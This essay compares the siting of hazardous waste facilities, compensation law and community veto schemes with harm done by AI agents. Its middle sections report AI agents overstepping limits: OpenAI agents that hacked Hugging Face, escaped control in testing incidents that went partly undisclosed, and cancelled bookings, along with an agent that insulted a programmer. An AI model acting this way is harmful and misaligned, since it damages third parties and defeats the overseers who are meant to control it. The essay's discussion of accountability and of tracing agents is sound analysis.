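Weak political resistance explains where hazardous facilities are built better than cheap land does. A company that expects lawsuits and hostile hearings will include their cost when it compares sites. Suppose one plot costs $1 million but its neighbours have a 60% chance of causing a delay that costs $5 million, while another plot costs $1.5 million and its neighbours have only a 10% chance of causing the same delay. The expected totals are $4 million and $2 million, so the company buys the more expensive land.

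Hamilton's *Testing for Environmental Racism* (1995) examined where commercial hazardous waste companies planned to expand between 1987 and 1992. Zip codes where they planned to expand were 25% non-white on average, against 18% for the others. But voter turnout, which Hamilton used as a sign of how readily residents would organise, explained the choice better than race did. His data covered expansions, not new facilities, which usually arouse more opposition.

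North Carolina considered more than 90 locations and narrowed them to two that it rated as essentially equal, one in Warren County and one in Chatham County. Chatham County owned its site and refused to sell, and the state had no power to force a sale. The ability to resist a facility seems to have mattered in Michigan too. In a 2005 study, Saha and Mohai found no clear racial or economic gap in siting there until the 1970s, and a wider one in the 1980s. By then the scandal at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built around buried chemical waste, had taught many Americans to fight such facilities, and affluent white communities were better placed to win.

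Discrimination is harder to isolate. A federal court rejected the claim that race had determined the choice of Warren County, noting that nobody had raised it in the earlier hearings. But discrimination doesn't require anyone to target a neighbourhood today. In the early and mid-twentieth century, American cities drew industrial zones around Black neighbourhoods, and banks and estate agents kept Black families from buying elsewhere. A company that now looks only for industrially zoned land will still find much of it next to Black neighbourhoods. Mohai and Saha call this "side-effect" discrimination. Statistical controls for race can't separate it from deliberate targeting, so the case histories matter.

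*Environmental Justice* (2019), by the economists Spencer Banzhaf, Lala Ma and Christopher Timmins, reviews all these explanations and gives more weight than most sociologists do to households sorting by price. People who can afford clean surroundings bid up home prices there, and people with less money live in cheaper, more polluted areas. This sorting would leave poorer households closer to hazardous plants even if companies had placed the plants at random. It also affects who gains from a cleanup, because homeowners' property rises in value while tenants may face higher rents and have to leave.

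The best evidence for sorting comes from following families rather than places. Jeremy Pais and colleagues (2014) tracked the moves of Black and white households between 1991 and 2007. Among households that moved often, white households went to progressively cleaner neighbourhoods and Black households to progressively dirtier ones. Differences in income and education didn't account for this, so price alone can't explain sorting. Sorting and siting can also reinforce each other, since a neighbourhood that better-off residents are leaving loses the people most able to fight the next proposed facility.

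### Causing pollution and breathing it

Living near a facility is a burden, but these studies don't measure who benefits from it. Tessum, Apte and colleagues (2019), in *Inequity in consumption of goods and services adds to racial–ethnic disparities*, measured this for fine particles, the most harmful common form of air pollution in the United States. They traced each racial and ethnic group's purchases through the supply chain to the farms, power plants and lorries that emit the particles, then modelled where the particles go and who breathes them.

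White Americans breathe about 83 units of air pollution for every 100 that their consumption causes people to breathe. The figure is about 156 for Black Americans and about 163 for Hispanic Americans. Differences in how much each group consumes and in how polluted its air is contribute about equally to the gap. These figures are averages over very large groups, and they leave out wages and profits from the polluting industries.

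Exposure also fell by roughly half for all three groups between 2002 and 2015, but the inequity remained high. The decline was a success in terms of health, and would satisfy someone who accepts a risk whenever total harm falls. It would still not meet Hansson's demand for a fair share of the benefits.

The data centres that run AI models raise a version of this problem, though their locations only partly follow the hazardous waste pattern. The largest cluster in the world is in Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the richest counties in the country, where companies found fibre-optic cables and cheap power early. But when Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, it chose an industrial area near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that formerly enslaved people founded. Gas turbines supplied some of the power, and in 2025 a legal advocacy group counted about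 35 on the site without permits. The county later approved 15.

Much of the harm from data centres occurs away from the buildings, because their electricity often comes from power plants in other counties. Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues modelled that pollution in *The Unpaid Toll* (2024) and estimated that the health cost per household in some disadvantaged communities could be 200 times that in the least affected ones. These model estimates describe where the pollution lands, not how companies choose sites. AI may also help residents oppose new facilities. *EJAI* (2026) describes a tool for data-centre disputes in which one AI role speaks for affected communities and opposes new centres while harms to those communities remain unresolved. If weak resistance attracts facilities, making opposition easier could change where they go, though there is no evidence yet that this tool has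 done so.

### From landfills to agents

A robotaxi depot, like a waste facility, has a fixed location, needs a large plot and annoys its neighbours. Cheap land and old industrial zoning should therefore influence where depots go in almost the same way. This is an inference, and the evidence so far is a handful of disputes like the one in affluent Santa Monica. If wealthy areas push depots out this way, the remaining depots will tend to be in places where neighbours didn't complain or were ignored. Robotaxi companies also want to park close to their riders, which works against this pattern and hardly affects waste companies.

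An online agent has no address, so each mechanism has to work differently or not at all.

Land cost carries over least well to AI agents, because an agent pays nothing to be on one website rather than another. Reaching a goal does take effort, though, and an agent that tries several routes will get through wherever the protection is weakest. The gym and the German wiki are evidence that weak protection lets agents in, but they don't show that it determines where agents go. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though it had its own security staff.

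The effect of resistance carries over better to AI agents. Neighbours who can organise make a landfill harder to build, and victims who can trace an agent and complain put pressure on its developer to repair it. Suppose an agent has one fault that affects only large booking sites and another that affects only small ones, and the developer fixes either fault after ten complaints. If half the victims on large sites complain, about 20 people lose something before the fix. If only one victim in 100 complains on small sites, about 1,000 do. This difference arises without anyone targeting small sites, and the two faults may have been equally common at first.

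The example is invented, but parts of it match the record. Hugging Face noticed and publicised its breach, and it learned who was responsible far sooner than the wiki's volunteers did. But Services Australia, though far more powerful than any group of volunteers, took months to learn even that there had been a breach. The ability to detect harm may matter more than wealth or influence, though they often go together.

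Software agents seem unlikely to discriminate against a particular group in most of these cases, since an agent that cancels a booking or copies a file usually has no information about the person's race. It is more plausible that agents harm some groups more as a side effect of past discrimination. Past discrimination affects income, and income may affect whether someone relies on a free email account, an underfunded clinic or a school with no security staff. Nobody has measured whether agents do more damage in such places, so this is still speculation, and much weaker than the corresponding claim about depots, which rests on zoning maps that are still in force.

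Household sorting also has an online counterpart. Customers who can pay may leave a badly protected service for a better one, and those who can't will stay. This sorting could happen faster because changing apps is easier than changing houses. But people on Medicare have no equivalent programme to switch to, and most people's records sit with dozens of organisations they never chose. The facility research also gives little reason to treat sorting as the main mechanism, since Mohai and Saha found that most of the demographic change had begun before the facility came.

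A landfill burdens the same few streets for decades, while an agent may harm a customer in Melbourne today and a chemistry teacher somewhere else tomorrow. Losses from agents could therefore spread quite evenly over time, unless they keep falling on the same sorts of people because those people are poorly protected and don't speak up.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers already have a method for studying depots. They would list every robotaxi depot with its opening date, find out who lived within a kilometre at the time, and compare them with the people around other plots of similar size, zoning, price and distance from riders. If the chosen plots had poorer or less organised neighbours than equally suitable ones, weak resistance would probably explain the choice. The list should include abandoned proposals, because resistance is clearest there. A study of a few dozen depots might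 find a gap without explaining it, as GAO's study of four landfills did.

For online agents, the study has to start from a random sample of websites and services, chosen before anyone looks at incidents. Researchers would record how well each one is protected, how many agents visit it and roughly how well off its users are. They would then take a year's incidents from developers' logs, because victims' reports would miss the people least able to notice. The possible explanations predict different results:

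- If harm simply follows traffic, sites with equally many agent visits will suffer equally often.
- If weak protection selects victims, poorly protected sites will suffer more at the same level of traffic.
- If complaints drive repairs, sites will suffer at similar rates just after an agent's release, and the gap will widen as the developer fixes the faults that vocal users report.

If agents harmed users on 1% of poorly protected sites in a year and 0.5% of well-protected ones, researchers would need to study about 4,700 sites of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

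Researchers would also have to avoid an online form of the census-tract mistake. A software supplier in a rich city may hold the records of patients at clinics in poor rural counties, and researchers who stopped at the supplier's address would count a breach there as harm to the rich city. Mohai and Saha got a different answer by looking at who lived near each plant. For agents, researchers would have to trace the damaged bookings, files and accounts to the people they belonged to, and survey a sample of those people about their income, whether they knew what had happened, and whether they or anyone they knew used an agent.

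## Whether compensation reaches the people harmed

To be compensated, a person harmed by an AI agent must notice the loss, learn that an agent caused it, and find out whose agent it was. She also needs a legal claim and a defendant who can pay. Some claims over self-driving cars have led to payment. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within weeks of her death, and a woman dragged by a Cruise robotaxi reportedly received at least $8 million. As far as the public record shows, no third party has received money for harm caused by a software agent, though some may have settled privately.

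### Noticing the harm and finding the owner

The best evidence on whether outsiders can complain comes from Shi and DiFranzo's audit of 46 research papers and 17 other documents about agents, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks. Of the 63, 30 clearly showed effects on third parties. One clearly showed a way for someone to challenge an agent's action and get a review, but it was general work on designing AI that people can contest and didn't describe a running agent. Such a process was partly visible in 28 of the others, unclear in 31 and visibly missing in three.

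Shi and DiFranzo's study can't show how many companies handle complaints well. They chose documents that were unusually detailed about how agents run, one person did the main coding, and researchers have no reason to print a complaints address in a paper. A company may have a good process that it never describes. But an outsider isn't the company's customer, so a process she can't find in public is of little use to her.

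Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected person may need to know only which action involved her, what authority the agent claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. She wouldn't need the agent's full log. A booking site could put all of this information in its cancellation email.

Developers often know more than they publish. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have harmed nobody outside the company, but outsiders can't check. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full set from investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

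In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says*). It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". This puts some pressure on developers but gives victims no grounds to sue.

Even if the person harmed learns that an agent was involved, the evidence about whose agent it was is usually split between two places. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the website has a record of what the agent did, and the company that hosts the language model has a record of which account was running it, but nothing connects the two records.

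Chocron and colleagues propose using a marker to trace an agent to the account behind it. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, for instance a reference code in a support message. The body then tells the model company what the text was and when the agent read it. The company searches its logs from around that time to find the account.

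When the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, a plain code works almost perfectly if it reaches the model. Some agents shorten a web page before the model sees it, but the best-placed codes got through more than 60% of the time when another language model condensed the page. A second kind of marker combines ordinary features, such as a topic and a tone, that survive rewording. With five features, it found 96% to 97% of marked sessions in tests on web pages, conversations and hacking exercises. It also wrongly matched 10.6% of unmarked web pages, 3.6% of unmarked hacking sessions and 1.5% of unmarked conversations. With 1,000 other conversations happening at the same time, it would match about 15 innocent accounts as well as the right one, so someone has to check the matches before charging anyone.

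The method needs the model company's cooperation and doesn't work for models that people run on their own machines. It also needs the agent to read the marker, and victims often discover the harm long after the agent has gone. Tracing the agent may still be possible then, because any long string unique to the session will do as a code. A gym could hand over the cancellation number its site had shown the agent, if the model company still had the logs. The removed customer couldn't make the request herself, because the scheme accepts requests only from authorised bodies.

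For Hugging Face, the search would have worked only if OpenAI had included its own test runs as well as its customers' accounts.

### Who would be paid for the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face had the strongest claim of any victim so far, but by late July it had made requests of OpenAI instead of suing. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents did and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Neither measure would have given anything specifically to the owners of the five customer datasets that the agents reached.

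The first lawsuit came from a bystander, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* that LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorisation. LASST isn't asking for damages, and Hugging Face isn't a party to the suit. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

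LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted that sort of loss in a 2023 case about a doctors' association, so the argument is plausible. But LASST is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't let private claimants recover damages, so even a complete victory would not compensate the victims.

California's own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, is much bigger. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that people who rely on connected computers shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. He alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking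 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has found.

Bonta is asking for several kinds of money, and little of it would go to the people the agents harmed:

- **Civil penalties** of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. California law splits these between the state and the county.
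- **Restitution**, which returns money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly. Under a 2003 ruling by the state's Supreme Court, this doesn't cover other losses, such as what Hugging Face spent rebuilding its machines. Customers who paid OpenAI because of misleading safety claims would have a better case.
- **Surrendered profits**, which would probably go to a state fund for victims of consumer fraud.
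- **Abatement**, meaning orders to remove the nuisance. This can involve a lot of money, since paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million over lead paint in Californian homes. But that money went towards removing the hazard, and families didn't receive it as compensation for past harm.

The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation by each defendant, the maximum is $400,000 in total. If each misled Californian counts as one violation and there are a million of them, the maximum is $2.5 billion per defendant. So the suit could give OpenAI a strong reason to be careful while doing almost nothing for the people the company harmed. That should largely satisfy someone who cares mainly about deterrence, but not someone who thinks the money is owed to the victims.

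Hugging Face and the dataset owners could still sue for themselves. California's anti-hacking law lets the owner of a computer or data claim compensation for losses, generally within three years.

### What the law lets a victim claim

The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. It also generally requires losses of at least $5,000 for a civil claim, which rules out most individuals. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed punitive damages for near-disasters, fears that an agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for and nobody would be legally responsible.

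Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the wording, and LASST relies on it. The law covers users as well as companies, so a Californian in the position of the Melbourne gym member couldn't use that defence either.

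AB 316 removes a defence without creating a claim, and a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly at fault. LASST must also show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference could matter a great deal, because a company that missed the signs may have been careless without knowing about the access.

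Two proposals in Congress would go further. On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, a standard close to negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would impose strict liability, holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Neither has become law. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) still described the Hawley-Murphy proposal as a bill on 25 November. Because that bill is about hacking, it wouldn't help Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer programmer whom a stranger's agent insulted in an article without hacking anything.

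The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so most agents in use today fall under the older rules unless their makers change them substantially. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company and have to wait for the national law.

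Only individuals can claim, and only for some losses.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A cyclist's injuries | Yes |
| Psychological harm that a doctor recognises | Yes |
| Family photos an agent deleted, with no backup | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Files used for work | No |
| A lost booking or a missed sale | No |
| Leaked medical records | No, though EU data protection law gives a separate claim |

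The directive deals with much of the problem of proof for the losses it does cover. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult. But manufacturers are not liable for a product they never put on the market or into service, and many of the best-documented incidents involved models that developers were still testing. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside any business, which might protect the programmers of a tool like OpenClaw.

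The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Insurers

A legal claim is worth more if the defendant has insurance, and some insurers have been moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for other types of policy that applies to almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to use such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

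Insurers mainly worry that many losses will happen at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of about $400 million at one company, but not 10,000 simultaneous losses from one AI provider's mistake. A fault in one popular model could affect every business that uses it on the same day, whereas car crashes mostly happen independently of each other.

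Some companies now offer insurance for AI risks that other insurers are dropping. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for claims against businesses whose AI tools underperform. The policy pays when a tool's performance drops from an agreed starting point, so it might not cover harm to a stranger by an agent that was working as well as it ever had. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, audits agents against its own standard before arranging insurance. The audits should let insurers check whether deployers have the safeguards they claim, and charge them less if they do.

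All of these policies protect the business that buys them. The victim still has to trace the agent and usually establish liability before an insurer pays. Britain chose a better arrangement for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the injured person directly and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. California requires self-driving car companies to show that they can cover $5 million in judgments, but it has no comparable general requirement for people who connect an agent to the internet.

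### Two no-fault schemes

People most often suggest the American vaccine injury programme as the precedent for AI. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Somebody who develops a listed injury within a set time after a vaccine doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The programme opened in 1988, and by 2025 people had filed more than 28,000 claims. It had decided about 25,000 of them and compensated about 12,000, at a total cost of roughly $5 billion.

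The US vaccine injury compensation programme is much slower than Congress intended. Congress wanted a decision within 240 days, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average. Thousands of autism claims, which waited for the outcome of test cases, account for part of the delay. The law also allows only eight special masters, the officials who decide the claims. It caps payment for pain and suffering at $250,000, the same figure as in 1986. The programme can pay a losing claimant's lawyer if the claim was reasonable, a feature that deserves copying.

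A separate American programme handles claims for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines. It received about 500 claims in its first decade. By mid-2024 it had received more than 13,000, decided about a quarter of them and found fewer than 100 eligible. A new fund for harm caused by AI agents could easily build up a similar backlog if one bad incident led to a sudden rise in claims.

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation has covered accidental injuries since 1974, regardless of who caused them. In return, New Zealanders gave up the right to sue for compensation. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot there can get treatment and most of her lost earnings without learning who owned the robot. The corporation accepts about two million claims a year in a country of about five million people. It must decide a straightforward claim within 21 days, and if it misses the deadline, the law treats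 the claim as accepted. Costs have risen lately, and people have been staying on payments for longer.

Both systems work because a doctor can confirm an injury. A fund for harm caused by software agents would have to confirm that someone lost a booking, and that an agent rather than a clerk or a glitch was responsible. New Zealand avoids having to identify who or what was responsible by covering accidents generally. A fund could do the same for some losses by paying for any unauthorised cancellation, whatever caused it, but then agent deployers would be paying for other people's mistakes.

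### Losses too small to claim

A small claim can succeed when the victim knows whom to blame. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812 because its chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. Moffatt was the airline's customer, had a screenshot and could use an online tribunal with low fees. The removed gym customer had none of those advantages, and her loss was much smaller.

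Joining many small claims into a class action can still leave most of the people harmed without compensation. A 2019 study by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that in the typical class action settlement, only 9% of the people who received a notice filed a claim, even though a settlement was already available to them.

Paying people automatically looks more promising. Before Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, introduced such a scheme, it estimated that customers received compensation for about 1.1 million of the 7.2 million slow repairs, missed appointments and similar failures each year. Since 2019, participating companies have had to pay fixed amounts without waiting for a complaint. A booking site could do something similar, since it knows whose reservation was cancelled. If agents wrongly cancel 10,000 reservations a year on a large site and each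 is worth $20, no customer will sue, but the site could credit them all and bill the responsible deployers a total of $200,000. The site may not want to do this because it would have to admit that its security had failed, so the law would probably have to require it.

### Unknown owners and users without money

Lopez, who runs an advocacy group called the AI Rights Institute, points out that California could sue over Hugging Face because the agents belonged to OpenAI. An agent that had copied itself to a rented server and controlled its own funds might have no identifiable owner, though Lopez says nobody has documented such an agent yet. Some agents already have owners who never come forward, as Shambaugh found.

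One response is to give agents verifiable identities. On 10 November the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, a project that aims to do for agents roughly what domain names and security certificates do for websites. This will help with agents whose owners register them. Unregistered agents need a different answer, and one model is Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy to pay people injured by uninsured or hit-and-run drivers. The Bureau generally won't pay for property damage by an unidentified vehicle unless somebody was also seriously injured, partly because such claims are easy to invent. A fund for harm done by anonymous agents would face the same problem, and perhaps a worse one, since anyone who missed a payment could falsely blame an unidentified agent.

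A user whose agent caused harm may be unable to pay, even if he can be identified. His household insurance probably won't help, because ordinary home policies cover injuries and damaged property, not a stranger's lost booking. Letting the victim also claim against the developer would solve this where the developer was at fault or strictly liable. Otherwise somebody has to require insurance, most naturally when users sign up with the model company. The company could include basic cover in the price of any account that can act on other people's systems, though this wouldn't reach people who run models at home.

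### Measuring whether payment works

Even if only a moderate share of the people harmed drop out at each step, almost none of them are paid in the end. The 9% who claim is the Federal Trade Commission's figure, and the other shares in this example are invented.

| Step | Share who get through | People left out of 1,000 harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the harm | 50% | 500 |
| Finds out who is responsible | 25% | 125 |
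| Makes a claim | 9% | 11 |
| Wins or settles | 70% | 8 |
| Collects the money | 90% | 7 |

If everyone who noticed the harm could trace the agent, 28 people would be paid. A deployer whose agent does $50 of expected harm on each job would then expect to pay about 35 cents per job, too little to justify buying a $30 safeguard. If tracing stayed as poor as it is here but every traced victim received an automatic claim, 79 people would be paid. Doing both would raise the number to 315.

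Regulators could collect real numbers on compensation without much new law, starting with OpenAI's 80 or so incidents. For each one, a regulator could ask whether anybody outside the company lost something, when OpenAI told them, whether they asked for money and what they received. If most identifiable victims got an offer within a few months that they thought covered the loss, compensation would be working, at least for large developers. If California wins its case and the victims still have nothing, that would show that the state can punish a developer without the victims being compensated.

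Deterrence needs a separate test, because a fund can pay every victim while deployers carry on as before. The test is whether harmful incidents per million tasks fall after deployers start paying, compared with similar deployers who don't yet have to. The EU's staggered start allows a rough version of this comparison. Agents released just after 9 December 2026 face the new rules and those released just before mostly don't, so if strict liability makes manufacturers more careful, the newer agents should cause fewer injuries and destroy less personal data. Developers constantly improve their agents for other reasons, so a small difference would be weak evidence. Losses that the directive leaves out, such as cancelled bookings, provide a check. If those fell just as fast, the new liability probably wasn't the cause.

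## What happened when communities could refuse or were paid to accept

Lawsuits, insurance and compensation funds pay people after something has gone wrong. A company can also offer neighbours money beforehand to accept a risk, or a government can let them refuse it. Neither approach has been tried much with AI agents, but governments and waste companies have tried both for about fifty years while looking for sites for nuclear and hazardous waste.

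### The offer that halved support

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village of about 2,000 people. Nagra, which disposes of radioactive waste for Switzerland's nuclear plants, wanted to bury low- and medium-level waste under the nearby Wellenberg mountain. Interviewers asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository, and 50.8% said yes. The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community. The amount varied between about $2,200 and $6,500 per person per year.

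Support fell to 24.6%, so at least 80 people withdrew their agreement after hearing about the money. The size of the payment made no significant difference. Interviewers then offered more to everyone who had refused, as much as $8,700, and only one person changed their mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also surveyed 206 people in places that Nagra was considering for another repository. Support there fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to the blog post *Crowding-out* (Solving for Pattern, 2013).

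The two economists explained the drop as motivation crowding-out, in which payment weakens people's other reasons for doing something. Some residents had agreed because Switzerland's waste had to go somewhere. Once they were offered money, they judged the repository as a deal, and many found it unattractive.

Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, set out the idea as a formula. A resident chooses a level of support s to maximise

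p(s)(b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s).

Here p(s) is the chance that the project goes ahead, b and e are its benefit and harm to the resident, r is the payment, c(s) is the effort of supporting the project, and m(s, r) is the satisfaction of doing one's duty. A larger payment makes the project worth more to the resident, which raises her support. It can also reduce her satisfaction from supporting it, and if that effect is stronger, paying her more makes her less willing to support the project.

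### Other explanations and later tests

Only one resident accepted the higher amount, so the others probably weren't refusing in the hope of a better offer. It is more plausible that they took the money as a warning. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that a project is dangerous, and that developers offer money for 80% of dangerous projects and 40% of safe ones. An offer should then raise her estimate to about 18%. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked, only about 6% of respondents saw a link between the size of the payment and the risk. But people may not know, or may not want to say, what changed their minds.

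The survey's design is a further problem, because everyone answered the unpaid question first and no group heard only the paid version. Someone who has just agreed out of duty may find an immediate offer of cash insulting, even if she would have accepted the same package had she heard it all at once.

Simora and colleagues randomly assigned about 7,000 German households to different versions of a question about new power lines nearby. With no payment, 66.8% said they would vote for the lines. Support was significantly lower among households offered €100 a year (62.0%) or €250 (61.4%). At €500 it was 64.4%, and the difference from no payment could be due to chance. Paying the community instead of the household had no significant effect.

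Offering money again reduced support, but by about 5 percentage points, compared with 26 in Wolfenschiessen. The warning effect also looks more important than the Swiss answers suggested, because 37% of those who voted against the lines said they had taken compensation as a bad sign. When the researchers left out city dwellers, who are unlikely to get a power line, none of the payments had a significant effect.

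Other studies differ on whether money helps. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) found that offering 1,001 Nevadans a yearly payment did not significantly reduce opposition. Their views depended more on the danger to future generations and their trust in the Department of Energy. But *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities* cites limited evidence from rural Wisconsin in 1980 that incentives could raise support. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) found in a randomised experiment that economic incentives reduced free-riding, in which people want nuclear power but not its waste.

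Wolfenschiessen also held a real vote. Année politique suisse, a yearbook of Swiss politics, records a 1994 agreement that promised the village 3.5 million francs a year for forty years, and the electricity company of the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, free power worth about the same. The village voted yes that June, a year after the survey suggested that money would halve support.

The canton controlled the permits for building underground, and in June 1995 its voters voted no by 52% to 48%, according to *The Swiss Concept*, a paper on the project's waste containers. In 2002 Nagra asked only to build a test tunnel, and 57.5% voted against it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the village, which stood to gain financially, was again in favour.

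The village's payment came to about 1,750 francs a year for each resident, and the canton's to about 100. People who stood to get more were more willing to accept, as ordinary economics predicts. This is a reason not to treat the survey as proof that paying people backfires. It doesn't refute crowding-out, because the actual money went to the municipality rather than to individuals, and the village might have voted yes without it.

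### Negotiated compensation in Massachusetts

American reformers in the early 1980s thought that communities opposed waste plants because they bore the burdens and got little in return. In *Facility Siting and Public Opposition*, O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson (1983) proposed that developers negotiate compensation with the people nearby.

Massachusetts had already passed a similar law in 1980, the *Massachusetts Hazardous Waste Facility Siting Act*. Under the act, a developer first announces its plans. The town forms a local assessment committee, can get a grant for technical advice, and negotiates a siting agreement that may include payments. Neighbouring towns can also ask for compensation. If the talks reach an impasse, the matter goes to arbitration.

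Developers proposed a handful of projects during the 1980s and built none of them. The best known, an incinerator that Clean Harbors planned for Braintree, collapsed after years of local opposition. The law relied on residents to bargain over terms, but many disputed whether the plant was safe or whether the state needed it. In surveys of Massachusetts towns during the 1980s, the political scientist Kent Portney found that few opponents changed their minds when he offered various kinds of compensation. Measures that reduced the risk, such as regular safety inspections, persuaded more people than money did.

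The arbitration rule probably made things worse. A town that started negotiating could end up with terms it had not accepted, so fighting from the beginning was safer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wisconsin also backed its negotiations with arbitration and has produced many agreements. Most of those were for ordinary landfills, which towns understand and need for their own rubbish.

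### Nevada's objection

American states resisted federal searches for a nuclear waste site throughout the 1960s and 1970s, as Western Confluence's *Principles for siting a nuclear waste repository* recounts. Congress responded in 1982 with a law that was supposed to ensure a fair comparison of several sites. A state could object to being chosen, but majorities in both houses of Congress could override the objection.

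In 1987 Congress dropped the comparison and told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Governor Kenny Guinn filed the state's objection in April 2002. The House of Representatives overrode it by 306 votes to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39.

The United States still has no repository for this waste. Nevada kept fighting in court, and in 2007 one of its senators, Harry Reid, became Senate majority leader. The Obama administration abandoned the project around 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion. Nye County, where the mountain is, had largely supported the repository, so Nevada, like Switzerland, had a willing host inside an unwilling region.

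Nevada could not legally stop the project, but it had enough political power to make it fail. Few communities beside hazardous waste plants have a senator who sets the agenda in Washington.

### Sweden, Finland and Canada

Swedish law lets a municipality refuse a nuclear waste repository. The government can override a refusal in narrow circumstances but has never done so. SKB, the waste company owned by Sweden's nuclear operators, began in the 1990s by studying municipalities that agreed to be studied. Two northern ones, Storuman and Malå, voted no in local referendums, and SKB left.

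SKB eventually chose between two municipalities that already had nuclear facilities, Östhammar and Oskarshamn. In 2009 both agreed with the industry on a package of local investment worth up to 2 billion kronor. Three quarters would go to the municipality SKB did not choose, and the one that got the repository would receive the rest, along with the jobs. SKB chose Östhammar, whose council approved the plan in 2020, and construction began in 2025.

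Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland as it is in Sweden?* reports 84% local approval. The mayor, who was critical of nuclear power, credited people's familiarity with the existing plant and a long, open dialogue. One of the few remaining opponents thought people were simply tired. The process lasted decades, so both explanations could be true.

Finland gave its municipalities a veto that the national government could not override. Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, accepted a nuclear waste repository in January 2000 by 20 council votes to 7. Posiva, the waste company, had agreed to lease the municipality's old people's home and lend the municipality money for a new one. NWMO (2022), the industry-funded organisation responsible for Canada's nuclear waste, reported that Posiva had applied for a licence to operate the repository.

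Canada began its own search in 2010 by inviting communities to volunteer, and 22 did. By 2024 two candidate areas remained, both in Ontario. Ignace, a small town that had lost its mines, declared itself willing that July, after about 77% of residents who took part in a poll said yes. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, a First Nation, voted in November to let the project move to detailed study of the site. NWMO chose the location ten days later.

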